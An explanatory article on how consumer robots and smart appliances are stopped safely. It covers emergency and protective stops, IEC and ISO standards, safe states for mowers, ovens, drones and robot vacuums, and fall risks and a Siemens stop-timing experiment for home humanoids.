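# Stopping consumer robots and smart appliances: human override and automatic safe states

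## What it means to stop a machine safely

Consumer robots move around the home and handle objects. Smart appliances, such as ovens and washing machines with sensors and software, do one job and usually stay in place. Either can injure someone, so a person must be able to stop it, and it must stop by itself if nobody does. Factory engineers have worked on both problems for decades and supplied most of the vocabulary.

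Suppose an AI-controlled household robot is carrying a pan of hot oil from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards it. The child's father, sitting at the table, may notice and press a stop button, or the robot's sensors may detect the child first. Either way, the robot has to respond within a second or two, and simply switching it off could spill the oil on the child.

The designer wants the product to reach a safe state, a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable and which the product can hold until someone intervenes. For a kitchen robot carrying a pan, that might mean standing still with the pan on the counter. A passive safe state, such as a stopped blade, lasts without power or computation. An active safe state, such as the robot holding the pan level in mid-air, lasts only while motors and software keep working.

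If the father presses the button, he triggers an emergency stop, which is a stop that a person deliberately triggers to end or avert danger. A protective stop is triggered by a sensor or a monitor, without human action. A monitor is a component that checks the product and triggers a stop or a request for help when it detects a possible problem. If a sensor triggers a stop when nothing is wrong, for example by reacting to a coat on a chair, engineers call it a false stop.

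The father could also tell the robot to put the pan down. This is an override, a user's command that takes precedence over what the AI is doing. The AI could also make a handover, passing control to him or to a remote operator, who steers or advises the robot from elsewhere and usually works for its maker. If nobody responds, a fallback controller can take over from the AI. This is a fixed routine whose only function is to bring the robot to its safe state.

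### Stop categories and the reset

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the machine's power. The three categories come from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery*, and Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, gives their wording.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A countertop blender that loses power when someone lifts the lid stops this way. Nothing brakes the blade, so it keeps spinning for a moment. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of a machine while it coasts down, and this also applies to fingers in a blender. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered long enough to bring the motion under control, then cuts the power. A washing machine, for example, brakes its drum before cutting power to the motor. A category 2 stop ends the motion in the same controlled way but leaves the power on, as when a robot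 freezes with its pan held level.

No stop category is best for every product. Category 0 leaves the fewest possible electrical faults, but the arm may drop the pan, and a two-legged robot may fall. Category 2 keeps the pan level, but because the motors still have power, a fault could start the arm moving again.

Industrial companies describe the limits of category 2 slightly differently. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, permits categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in danger and rules out category 2. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work beside people, assigns category 2 to protective stops, which a light curtain or laser scanner triggers when someone comes close. The red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. Because the motors stay powered in a category 2 stop, the company monitors the standstill, and a detected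 fault leads to a category 1 or 0 stop. This arrangement suits the pan better than wenglor's rule does, but it depends on the monitoring being as reliable as cutting the power.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires that after an emergency stop, no start command take effect until a person deliberately resets the stop by hand. The reset itself must not start the machine; that takes a separate command.

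The kitchen example shows why ISO calls for both steps. The father presses the button and runs to the child, who has crawled under the robot's arm and out of view of its cameras. If the robot resumed as soon as its sensors showed a clear floor, it would start moving with the child still under its arm, so a person has to look first. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance to the main standard on safety controls, adds that the control system must register a change in the reset button's signal, so a button that someone has taped down does not trigger a reset.

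The rules for restarting are looser after a protective stop than after an emergency stop. Universal Robots lets its arms resume from a protective stop either automatically or after a manual reset. Automatic resumption is reasonable where a light curtain covers the only way into a work area and nobody can stand between the curtain and the machine, but few living rooms meet those conditions.

### Why the stop button is a supplement

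ISO classifies the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which a manufacturer may not use in place of other safeguards, so a stop button alone does not make a robot safe. The earlier edition, ISO (1996), also described the emergency stop as a backup measure, for instance for when something else has failed.

The reason is the order in which European machinery law tells manufacturers to reduce risk, which DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) sets out. Manufacturers must first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add protection against the hazards that remain, and finally inform users about any risk that is left. For the pan-carrying robot, the first step might mean using a slow arm and a lidded pan, or not letting the robot carry hot oil at all. A protective stop that triggers when a child comes near belongs to the second step. The father's button helps only if he is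 in the room, sees the danger, and reaches and presses the button in time, and the manufacturer controls almost none of that.

ISO requires that a single human action on the button trigger the stop, at any time and in every operating mode, and that the stop override all other functions. However, the stop must not create new hazards or interfere with other protection, such as the release of a trapped person, so a gripper that has closed on someone's finger should still have a way to open after the stop.

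ISO also requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the person pressing it need not consider what will happen next. This matters more in a kitchen than in most factories. Someone stopping a cooking robot should not have to wonder whether it will drop the pan; the designer must work that out in advance. ISO exempts hand-held machines and those for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so the absence of a red button is not by itself a defect.

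### Detection, decision and reaction

A protective stop is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. DGUV describes it as a chain from input through logic to output. In the kitchen, a depth camera detects something child-sized near the pan, a processor determines that it is too close, and the motors and brakes react. The stop fails if any link fails, for example if the brake sticks.

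The 2023 edition of the controls standard, ISO 13849-1, requires designers to describe each safety function in writing before they build it. DGUV lists what the description must contain, including the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for a restart. Designers must also decide what happens when the power fails and which function takes priority when two conflict, such as when one requires the machine to stand still because a child is near and another requires it to move away because the stove is on fire.

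Response time is the time from the trigger to the end of hazardous motion or heating. In an invented example, the camera needs 0.1 seconds, the processor another 0.1 and the brakes 0.4, for a total of 0.6 seconds. The robot is moving toward the child at half a metre per second. It covers 0.1 metres before the brakes engage and, slowing steadily, another 0.1 metres before it stops. A child walking toward it at one metre per second covers 0.6 metres in the same time. The gap between them shrinks by 0.8 metres, so a stop triggered when the child is half a metre from the pan comes too late, and the oil is still hot after the robot stops.

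### What a performance level measures

Safety functions can fail. A safety function's performance level grades its reliability from a to e, with e the best, and depends partly on the rate of dangerous failures. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes a dangerous failure as one that prevents the function from operating when someone needs it, or makes it less likely to operate. Such a failure causes harm only later, for example if a child walks in while the protective stop isn't working.

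Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the bands from the standard's 2006 edition. The right-hand column below converts them into years of non-stop running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
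| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Consumer products sell in such large numbers that a failure expected once in a thousand years on one machine can happen every year across all of them. If 10,000 households each ran a robot for four hours a day, the robots would run for a total of 14.6 million hours a year, and their protective stops, at level d, would fail dangerously between about 1.5 and 15 times a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a household needs the stop and how soon someone notices that it has failed.

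The performance level a function needs depends on the risk, which BSI describes as a combination of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Universal Robots gives d as the level for hazardous robot applications. Its arms reach level d with two independent channels that check each other, so a single fault cannot disable the stop.

The failure rate in the table counts only broken parts, so it leaves out design errors, which matter a great deal for AI. If the camera, processor and brakes all work but the software that recognises people classifies a crawling baby as a cushion, the rate does not change. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The standard addresses such failures by requiring planning, review and testing during development, but it gives little guidance on how to do this for software that learned its task from examples. DGUV notes that the section on software contains no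 specific requirements for AI.

### What AI and the home change

Factory safety relies on knowing what the machine will do. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, describes a robot's movements as predictable if the objects it works on and its surroundings stay constant. A change in either can change the movements. OSHA adds that advances in AI, which let a robot adjust its program to what it senses, can create new hazards.

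Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announce a humanoid home robot from the California company 1X. Its AI model learned from real-world data, and its abilities are supposed to grow with every software update. In a press release, 1X also says the robot generates its own actions across countless scenarios. This flexibility is the selling point, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every movement the robot will make, and that a test of this month's software may not apply to next month's. A stop that relied on the same learned software would share its mistakes, which is a good reason to keep the monitor and the fallback controller simple and separate from that software.

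A second difficulty is that no installer assesses the rooms where home robots work. When a factory buys a robot arm from Universal Robots, the firm that installs it must assess the risks of the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm and the guards around it. The maker of a home robot must instead judge in advance what it might encounter, such as loose rugs, glass doors and dogs.

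OSHA's manual assumes that anyone teaching a robot its task by hand is a trained worker. Universal Robots is moving all its new arms to a handheld control with a three-position switch. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds the switch halfway, so it stops if the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. The switch is useless to someone at home who isn't holding it. Household users also get no training or supervision, and some of the people near the robot will be visitors who have never seen it before or children too young to understand it.

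### What people can buy in late 2026

NEO is the best-documented of the new home humanoids. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later, and promised the first US deliveries for 2026. The robot weighs 66 pounds and can lift over 150 pounds, according to Jang and colleagues. In *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (3 November 2026), Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and reported that 1X's chief executive promised robots would enter homes before the end of the year.

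NEO cannot yet do every chore alone. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described it as slow-moving and in need of help. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised its touch-sensing hands but judged that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Abdullahi, in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, reports that remote operators will partly control the first robots. 1X also lets owners book one of its experts to guide NEO through a chore it does not know, so early buyers will routinely see control pass from the robot to a person.

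Cheaper robots followed during 2026. In July, Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders for the Isaac 1, an $8,000 laundry-folding robot, according to *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026). The Nori A3, which owners can teach new tasks, costs $1,688, but *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) put the second production batch at just 100 units. The Flourish 1 came out in September at $3,555, and the headline *This $3,555 Humanoid Robot Is Slow, Basic, Cheap. Mission Accomplished* (Koetsier, 2026) fairly sums up the pitch.

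The difficulty of stopping a robot safely varies a good deal by product. Realbotix's tabletop humanoids, on pre-order for under $12,000 according to Thompson (2026) in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, have no arms, so they cannot carry a pan. UniX AI's Panther, by contrast, is a 176-pound humanoid that SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* (2026) counts among the robots now arriving in homes.

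Ward (2026), in *12 Of The Coolest Robotic Gadgets You Can Buy For The Home*, treats simpler machines such as robot vacuums and automatic pet feeders as the familiar part of a growing range. Cutting the power to a vacuum on a flat floor is usually enough to stop it safely.

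## Choosing a safe state when switching off is an option

Most household products can lose power without causing harm most of the time, as a robot vacuum can on a flat floor. The designer has to find the exceptions before customers do, such as when the vacuum is holding a glass in its gripper or a drone is flying over a road.

### The procedure

The designer starts by listing the ways the product could injure someone or damage the home. For each hazard, the designer asks what would happen if the power went off. If the hazard ends and no new one appears, off is the safe state. Otherwise, the designer considers what else the product could do, such as stand still with its motors on, put down its load or move away, and chooses the state with the least remaining risk.

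The list has to cover different points in the product's operation as well as different hazards. Cutting power to a washing machine is harmless during a cold rinse, but during a hot wash the machine is full of scalding water, so its door should stay shut. A safe state can also be unavailable when it is needed. For example, a drone that has lost track of its position cannot fly home. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so a product that relies on an active safe state also needs a passive one to move to before its power runs out.

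For familiar products, standards committees have already done much of this work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 60335, a family of safety standards for household appliances. Part 1 contains the general rules, and a separate document for each kind of product adds to or changes them. A companion standard, IEC 60730, covers the automatic controls inside appliances.

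Standards give makers of new kinds of products less guidance on safe states. The mower committee has specified what a mower must do when someone lifts it, but the maker of a vacuum with an arm will probably have to work out much of the product's safe behavior alone. Intertek (2026), a testing company, notes that IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. A maker may still need one if the product's own standard requires it or does not clearly define the safety functions.

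### Robot mowers

A robot mower works unattended and has a spinning blade underneath. It poses little danger once it has stopped and has no power, so switching it off is nearly always right. It is harder to decide how quickly the blade must stop and whether the wheels should stop with it.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, published the European version of the IEC's mower standard, 60335-2-107, as *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). It defines the manual stop as a device that overrides all other controls, cuts power to the motors and stops all moving parts. Under an amendment, *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), restarting after a manual stop takes two separate actions, a code of at least four characters or several keystrokes in response to prompts.

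When someone picks the mower up, or it tips over, hands and feet can reach the blade. CENELEC requires the blade to stop within two seconds of the lift or tilt sensor reacting. A hypothetical blade spinning at 3,000 turns a minute would still make 50 turns if it slowed evenly over those two seconds.

The distance the mower can travel in those two seconds depends on its speed, which the CENELEC standard limits indirectly by capping the energy of a collision at 5 joules. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so a 10-kilogram mower may hit something at no more than one metre per second. If its wheels kept turning at that speed, it would cover two metres before the blade stopped. At 0.4 metres per second, it would cover 0.8 metres.

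IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), an amendment to the international mower standard, requires a lift or tilt signal to stop the wheel drive as well. If the wheels slow evenly and take as long as the blade to stop, the distances halve to one metre and 0.4 metres. The mower may then drive in a different direction to try to free itself, but CENELEC requires the blade to stay still while it does.

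The two seconds begin only when the sensor reacts, so the sensor's setting matters as much as the time limit. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British edition of the European standard, records that the UK committee voted against the standard because it considered the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates excessive. If the angle refers to the tilt of the body, one edge of a mower 60 centimetres long would be 52 centimetres off the ground before the countdown began, and a child could easily get a hand under it.

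A mower that bumps into something needs a different response, because the blade is still under its cover. The mower must stop driving forward within a time *t* = *D*/*v*, where *D* is the distance from its front edge to the nearest point the blade can reach, and *v* is its speed. With 20 centimetres of cover and a speed of 0.4 metres per second, it has half a second. Even at full speed for that whole time, it would travel only 20 centimetres, so the blade would go no further than the point of contact.

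After a robot mower bumps into something, it turns away with its blade still running. If the obstruction sensor is still pressed after three seconds, the blade must stop. CENELEC also limits the mower's pushing force to 260 newtons in the first half second and 130 newtons afterwards, roughly the weight of 27 and 13 kilograms.

A mower can also lose the signal that marks the edge of its working area, for example when someone cuts the boundary wire. It must then stay within one metre of where it was and stop its blade within five seconds. At 0.4 metres per second, it would travel a metre in two and a half seconds, so it has to stop or turn in a circle well before the five seconds are up. The looser limit for the blade seems reasonable because a lost signal, unlike a lift, doesn't suggest that anyone is touching the mower.

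Test engineers repeat many of these checks with one electronic fault at a time. If the mower loses the boundary signal while a fault is present, CENELEC allows up to twice the normal distance and time. A person must then restart the blade by hand and gets only one attempt. This compromise is sensible because it lets a damaged mower stop late once but doesn't let it carry on as normal.

In the IEC's older tests, an engineer pushes a model of an adult's or a standing child's foot against a stationary mower. The IEC amendment adds the most realistic test, which represents a kneeling child. The mower drives with its blade spinning towards a model foot, toe first, in up to ten positions. The foot stays in place until the mower moves away or stops in a way that needs a manual reset, or until 20 seconds have passed. The spinning blade must not touch the foot at any point. The test therefore checks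 the cover, the sensor and the steering together.

### Ovens and hobs

Cutting the power to an oven doesn't immediately remove the burn hazard. Suppose an oven at 200°C stands in a kitchen at 20°C, and the temperature difference shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 40 minutes. These figures are invented, but exponential cooling is ordinary physics. The oven takes an hour to cool to 60°C, and anyone who reaches in during that hour can still get burned, even though the heating element switched off in a fraction of a second.

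Self-cleaning ovens are worse. They burn off grease at about 900°F (480°C), according to the electronics trade publication All About Circuits, which is hot enough to ignite anything left inside. On the same cooling curve, the oven would need more than an hour and a half to reach 60°C. The publication reports that ovens for Europe and the Americas must take two touches to start self-cleaning and only one to stop it, which makes the dangerous action harder than the safe one with almost no inconvenience to the owner.

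Switching an oven off should stop the heating but leave the cooling fan and any hot-surface light on and the door shut. Unplugging it also stops the heating, but turns off the warning light. On a hob, most of the remaining heat is in the pan, and burning oil keeps burning after the hob switches off, so an automatic shut-off has to act before the oil ignites.

Someone who starts an oven from the office can't see a hazard that a cook standing in front of it might notice, such as a plastic chopping board left inside. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to the general part of IEC 60335, sets out the basic rules for remote operation, which it defines as control by a command that can be given out of sight of the appliance, for instance over a network or by voice. An infrared remote control on its own does not count.

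Before an oven may take such commands, a person must set a control on the oven itself to remote operation, and the oven must visibly show that setting. The user must also set the cooking time before the oven starts, so it switches off on time even if the user's phone goes dead. Controls on the appliance take priority over remote ones, and the appliance needs a stop switch that people can easily see and reach. IEC does not require the stop switch for appliances that can run continuously, automatically or remotely without causing a hazard, such as fans and refrigerators.

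Walking to the oven is useful because it puts a person in front of it, but that person may not open the door, and a housemate may put the chopping board in afterwards. The definition also fits AI poorly. If the oven's own software starts preheating because the family usually eats at seven, nobody has given a command from out of sight. It is still sensible to apply the same rules, because a chopping board left inside would burn in either case.

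The IEC has since added to these rules. Annex U, new in the 2020 edition of the general part, IEC (2020), sets requirements against unauthorised access and failed transmissions over public networks. The IEC amended that edition in October 2025 with *Amendment 1* (2025). For cooking appliances, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024) adds requirements for operating ovens remotely and for induction hobs that regulate themselves, including those that do so remotely. It generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance, which is an important gap for homes.

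UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a testing company's guide to the network rules, includes the rule that matters most here, which is that an appliance's safe operation must not depend on remote communication. An oven whose only shut-off timer ran on the maker's server would break this rule, because the oven could stay on if the router failed. If the timer is in the oven, the server can still send an earlier stop command, and the oven will still switch off on time if the connection is lost.

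Power cuts create a subtler problem when they make an appliance start its programme again. If the voltage dips 50 minutes into an oven's one-hour programme, the processor may restart and the software may begin the hour again, so the food cooks for 110 minutes. In the IEC's test for this, engineers lower the voltage until the appliance stops responding, lower it by about another tenth, hold it there for a minute and then restore it. The appliance must either continue from the same point or wait for someone to restart it by hand.

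Switches can also fail. Most ovens turn their heating on and off with a relay, an electrically operated switch whose contacts can weld together. If they do, the heating continues even after the software commands it to turn off. To test for this fault under IEC standards, engineers bridge the relay contacts that operate during normal use. An oven needs a second way to interrupt the heating, such as a thermal cut-out that opens when the temperature gets too high.

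### Safety software inside appliances

IEC 60730 sorts control functions by how much safety depends on them. As Intertek explains the classes, nobody relies on a class A function for safety, so it needs no functional safety evaluation. A class B function prevents fire, electric shock or injury and must still do so after a single fault. A class C function prevents special hazards such as explosions and must do so even after a second fault. Meeting that requirement usually takes two separate channels, or one reliable channel with independent monitoring. Microchip, a chip maker, gives thermal cut-outs as an example of class B and automatic gas burner controls as an example of class C.

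An AI oven might use a camera to recognise a chicken and choose 180°C, while a separate cut-out switches off the heating at 300°C. The recipe software can be class A because the cut-out protects against its worst temperature errors. But the cut-out would not stop the oven from running at 250°C for eight hours with a chopping board inside. That requires a separate time limit, which the designer will only think of if long unattended heating is on the list of hazards.

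The boundary between classes B and C is less clear than the examples suggest. Microchip's *Software Classes* defines class B software as code that prevents hazards when something other than the software fails, and class C software as code that prevents hazards without help from other protective devices. Similarly, an earlier edition of the appliance standard, IEC (2001), required class C wherever a software failure alone would cause a hazard.

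If a home robot's software for recognising people is the only thing keeping a moving arm away from a child, Intertek's summary would put that software in class B, because the danger is injury rather than explosion. The 2001 rule would put it in class C, because there is no other safeguard. The 2001 rule is the better guide for AI because it lets the maker either build the software to a much higher standard or add a simple independent device, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, that stops the arm without relying on the software.

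Besides evaluating the code, engineers assessing a control under IEC 60730 analyze what happens when each component fails, then insert faults to check the analysis. They also expose the control to electromagnetic disturbance and review how the maker develops, tests and tracks its software. According to Intertek, the work continues after certification, with production-line tests and management of firmware versions.

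IEC required engineers to repeat the evaluation and relevant tests whenever a software change could influence the results of tests on the protective circuits. This is awkward for products that learn or receive frequent updates. A maker that mixed its recipe AI with its shut-off code might have to repeat the work with every update. UL Solutions reports that Annex U requires makers to keep network software separate from the rest. Keeping the AI separate too lets its developers change it often without changing the shut-off code that the test house evaluated.

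### A robot vacuum with an arm

Some robot vacuums have a folding arm that picks up socks and toys so that the vacuum can clean underneath. Stopping the wheels is easy, but stopping the arm is harder because the right response depends on what it is holding. It can drop a sock, but if it drops a glass, someone may step on the pieces. If it has closed on a cat's tail, it should let go at once.

Whether a power cut opens a gripper depends on how the maker built it. A gripper held shut by a spring keeps its grip without power, while one held shut by a motor may lose it. Choosing whether to use a spring therefore helps determine the safe state, so the maker has to consider it early.

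Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot stops 1,000 times with something in its gripper, and that 50 of those stops involve a breakable object and 5 involve a finger or a tail. The designer scores the harm of a broken object at 2, a pinch that lasts until someone frees the victim at 10, and a pinch prolonged by two seconds at 3. Letting go at once would break all 50 objects, for a total harm of 100. Freezing with the gripper shut would cause 5 long pinches, for a total of 50. Taking two seconds to lower the load to the floor before letting go would cause 5 short pinches, for a total of 15.

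Lowering first is the best option here, and it would still be best if the designer scored a long pinch at 30. Freezing, however, would then total 150 and become the worst of the three options. Designers should try several scores like this, because nobody can say exactly how much worse a trapped finger is than a broken glass.

The vacuum can lower its load only while the arm works. If the arm jams or the battery fails, the gripper reverts to its unpowered state. The software may also have misidentified what the gripper is holding. The most dependable solution is to change the product so that losing power is acceptable in every case, with a grip too weak to hurt a finger and an arm that lifts only light things a few centimetres. The owner then has to pick up the glasses, which seems an acceptable drawback.

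### Camera drones

A small four-rotor drone stays up only while its motors run, so cutting the power in flight makes it fall. Ignoring air resistance, a 250-gram drone that falls from 20 metres hits the ground after two seconds at about 20 metres per second, or 71 kilometres an hour. Its impact energy is 49 joules, nearly ten times CENELEC's limit for a mower collision. If it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it also lands 20 metres further on, possibly among people who were not below it when the power was cut.

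Hovering is a drone's natural first response when the pilot lets go of the controls or the radio link drops briefly. It keeps the drone away from things it has already avoided and gives the pilot time. But hovering is an active safe state that needs working motors, a reliable position estimate and a charged battery. A drone may not be able to hold its place in a strong wind.

Returning home suits a longer loss of contact, provided the drone knows where home is, has a clear route and leaves early enough. From 600 metres away, a drone flying at 10 metres per second gets back in one minute. A headwind of 5 metres per second halves its speed over the ground, so the trip takes two minutes, plus 15 seconds to descend from 30 metres at 2 metres per second. If the drone hovers in that wind until it has only two minutes of battery left, it will come down short of home.

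Landing a drone on the spot is better when its battery is low or its position reading is unreliable, because a slow descent under power does far less damage than a fall. The choice also depends on what is below. A field is fine, but the owner would lose the drone in a lake, and a driver may swerve if it comes down on a motorway. A drone above a road should move away from it before landing if it has some battery left.

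Cutting a drone's motors in flight is right in only a few cases. If the rotors have caught someone's hair at head height, the fall is short and the rotors are doing the harm. If the drone is flying out of control towards a crowd, dropping it into an empty field may be the least bad option. Once it has landed, off is the best state again. A drone therefore needs separate commands for "stop moving" and "stop the motors", and the pilot must not be able to confuse them. Two-legged robots have a similar problem because they also fall without power.

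### When "off" does the harm

With some products, such as an electric lock on a front door, the danger comes mainly from switching off. If the lock stays shut when the power fails, it keeps burglars out but can trap a family in a fire. If it opens, the family can leave, but anyone can walk in. The maker can avoid this choice by keeping the outside locked and fitting a mechanical handle on the inside that always opens the door, without power or software. The door of a self-cleaning oven needs to stay locked when the power fails, because nobody is inside and opening it before it cools is dangerous.

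Heating shows how much the length of a stop can matter. Suppose a house at 20°C loses its heating when it is −5°C outside, and the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors shrinks by a factor of *e* every 50 hours. These figures are also invented. The house reaches freezing point after about 80 hours, though pipes in outside walls will freeze sooner. An AI energy manager that turns off the heating for an afternoon does no harm, but if it turns off the heating at the start of a two-week holiday, the pipes may burst. A simple thermostat that keeps the house above 5°C, and that the AI cannot switch off, removes most of this risk.

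The general appliance rules give little guidance on such cases. To decide whether a remotely operated appliance needs a stop switch, IEC considers whether the appliance can keep running without creating a hazard. Refrigerators, water heaters, and the motors of doors and rolling shutters meet this criterion. But it doesn't cover the hazards of stopping, which can be dangerous when a refrigerator is full of insulin or a shutter is left halfway down the only escape window.

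The table applies the procedure to the products above.

| Product and moment | Hazard | Safe state | Trigger | What is lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower, lifted or tipped | Blade reaches a hand or foot | Blade and wheels stopped | Lift or tilt sensor; stop button | Some grass stays long |
| Mower, boundary signal lost | Mower leaves the garden with its blade on | Blade and wheels stopped | Loss of signal | Someone has to restart or fetch it |
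| Oven left on | Fire, burns | Heating off, door shut, fan and warning light on | End of set time; thermal cut-out; stop switch | A half-cooked meal |
| Hob with a pan of oil | Oil ignites | Heating off, pan left in place | High temperature; user | Dinner is late |
| Vacuum holding an object | Pinched finger, broken glass | Load on the floor, gripper open, power off | Stop button; blocked arm | The object stays in the way |
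| Drone, radio link lost | Collision or fall | Hover, then return and land | Loss of link; low battery | The rest of the flight |
| Drone, rotors touching a person | Cuts | Motors off | Separate motor-cut command | Possibly the drone |
| Front-door lock, power lost | People trapped in a fire | Inside handle opens, outside stays locked | Loss of power | Unlocking by phone |
| Heating during a frost | Burst pipes | Low heat, with the house above 5°C | Independent thermostat | Full heating, though not frost protection |

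## Stopping a robot that falls when power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright by using its motors to correct its balance many times a second, shifting its weight or moving a foot. If the motors lose power while it is standing or walking, it falls. A category 0 stop therefore makes the robot fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop.

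### How hard a home humanoid falls

1X's *NEO*, the product page for the company's home humanoid, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres) and a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms). For a rough estimate of its fall, treat the robot as a uniform rod that tips over with its lower end fixed to the floor. The rod's centre of mass starts at half its height and ends at floor level, so the fall releases

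*E* = *mgh*/2 = 30 × 9.81 × 1.68 / 2 ≈ 250 joules,

where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *h* the height. That is about 50 times the 5 joules that CENELEC allows when a robot mower bumps into something.

All of this energy goes into rotation. A rod's moment of inertia about one end is *mh*²/3, so its top lands at a speed of √(3*gh*), or about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). A ball dropped from the same height would land at 5.7 metres per second. The top of the rod lands faster because the lower parts transfer some of their energy to it.

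Unlike a rod, a real robot has unevenly spread mass, and its knees and hips fold when the motors go slack, which probably slows the head. NEO also has a soft lattice body. 1X lists a head injury criterion below 250 but does not state what kind of collision the figure covers. Engineers calculate the criterion from how strongly and how long a blow accelerates a person's head.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The rod starts from rest, whereas walking at NEO's listed speed of 1.4 metres per second adds about 29 joules. The rod also carries nothing, but a 55-pound load, the most NEO can carry, would add about 245 joules if the robot held it a metre above the floor. The estimate shows only the rough scale of the problem, but even if the joints absorbed nine-tenths of the 250 joules, the rest would be five times the mower limit.

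A rod that starts from rest with a five-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. An alert adult might step clear in that time, but a toddler probably would not.

A study group at IEEE (2025), the international engineers' association, describes the danger zone as a circle around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving. The group offers this as an illustration, not a recommended rule. For NEO, the circle would be 3.4 metres across, which is wider than many kitchens.

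### Why locking the joints is not enough

A robot arm on a fixed base is usually safe once its brakes have locked every joint and its power is off. Locking the joints of a walking robot freezes it in mid-stride, and IEEE warns designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

Most robot safety standards don't cover robots that fall when power is cut because they were written for robots with fixed or naturally stable bases. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, calls for minimising the risk of overturning and refers to wheelchair tests, which according to IEEE do not cover robots that balance themselves.

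ISO is developing a standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. The standard has reached the committee draft stage. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the finished standard is due around mid-2028.

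The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A maker of home humanoids can borrow ideas from the draft, but homes will still lack the standard they need most, one for stopping these robots safely. Until that standard exists, the maker has to decide what a safe stop is and how to prove that the robot can perform one.

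### The Siemens experiment

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at the engineering company Siemens (2026) looked for the exact point at which established safety methods stop working for a humanoid. Their humanoid, a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, picked up a one-inch cube and carried it between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area.

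A conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the curtain's beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command to the robot over a wireless link with built-in error checks. The robot then had to stop walking and stand still until a person reset the system.

The team built everything outside the robot from certified components, so engineers can calculate how often this external chain would fail. To show the method, the team cites a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, which has about 0.007 dangerous failures per million hours, better than performance level e requires. Two contactors, the heavy-duty switches that cut power to the motors, account for about a fifth of that rate.

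The G1 setup has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. It relies instead on the wireless link and the robot's own balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and the onboard computer that receives the stop command is an ordinary one with no safety rating, so no performance level is claimed for the complete system. The experiment shows which part developers need to work on, which makes it more useful than a general warning that humanoids are hard to certify.

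The authors also give a time for each step between a person breaking the beams and the robot standing still.

| Step | Time in milliseconds | Basis | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | Data sheet | External chain |
| Safety input registers the signal | 4 to 10 | Settings | External chain |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 | Measurement | External chain |
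| Stop command crosses the wireless link | 30 to 39, with a limit of 192 | Measurement and settings | External chain |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5 to 20 | Measurement | Robot |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 | Measurement from video | Robot |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, the sum of the longest times if the wireless link takes 39 milliseconds. But the system allows the link up to 192 milliseconds before treating it as lost, and they describe this limit as the upper bound on transmission time. With 192 milliseconds, the worst case is about 1.27 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed ISO 13855 assumes for positioning light curtains, covers another 24 centimetres in the extra time.

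The robot itself accounts for about 80% of the 1.27-second delay, so a faster light curtain or controller would help very little. Most of the delay is in the legs, the part that nobody can yet certify.

#### Why stopping in mid-step takes longer

A walking robot can slow down fairly quickly when both feet are on the ground. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, freezing would usually make the robot fall. It has to put that foot down where it can catch its weight before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues conclude that safety distances must allow for this slower case, since a child could run into the room at any point in the robot's stride.

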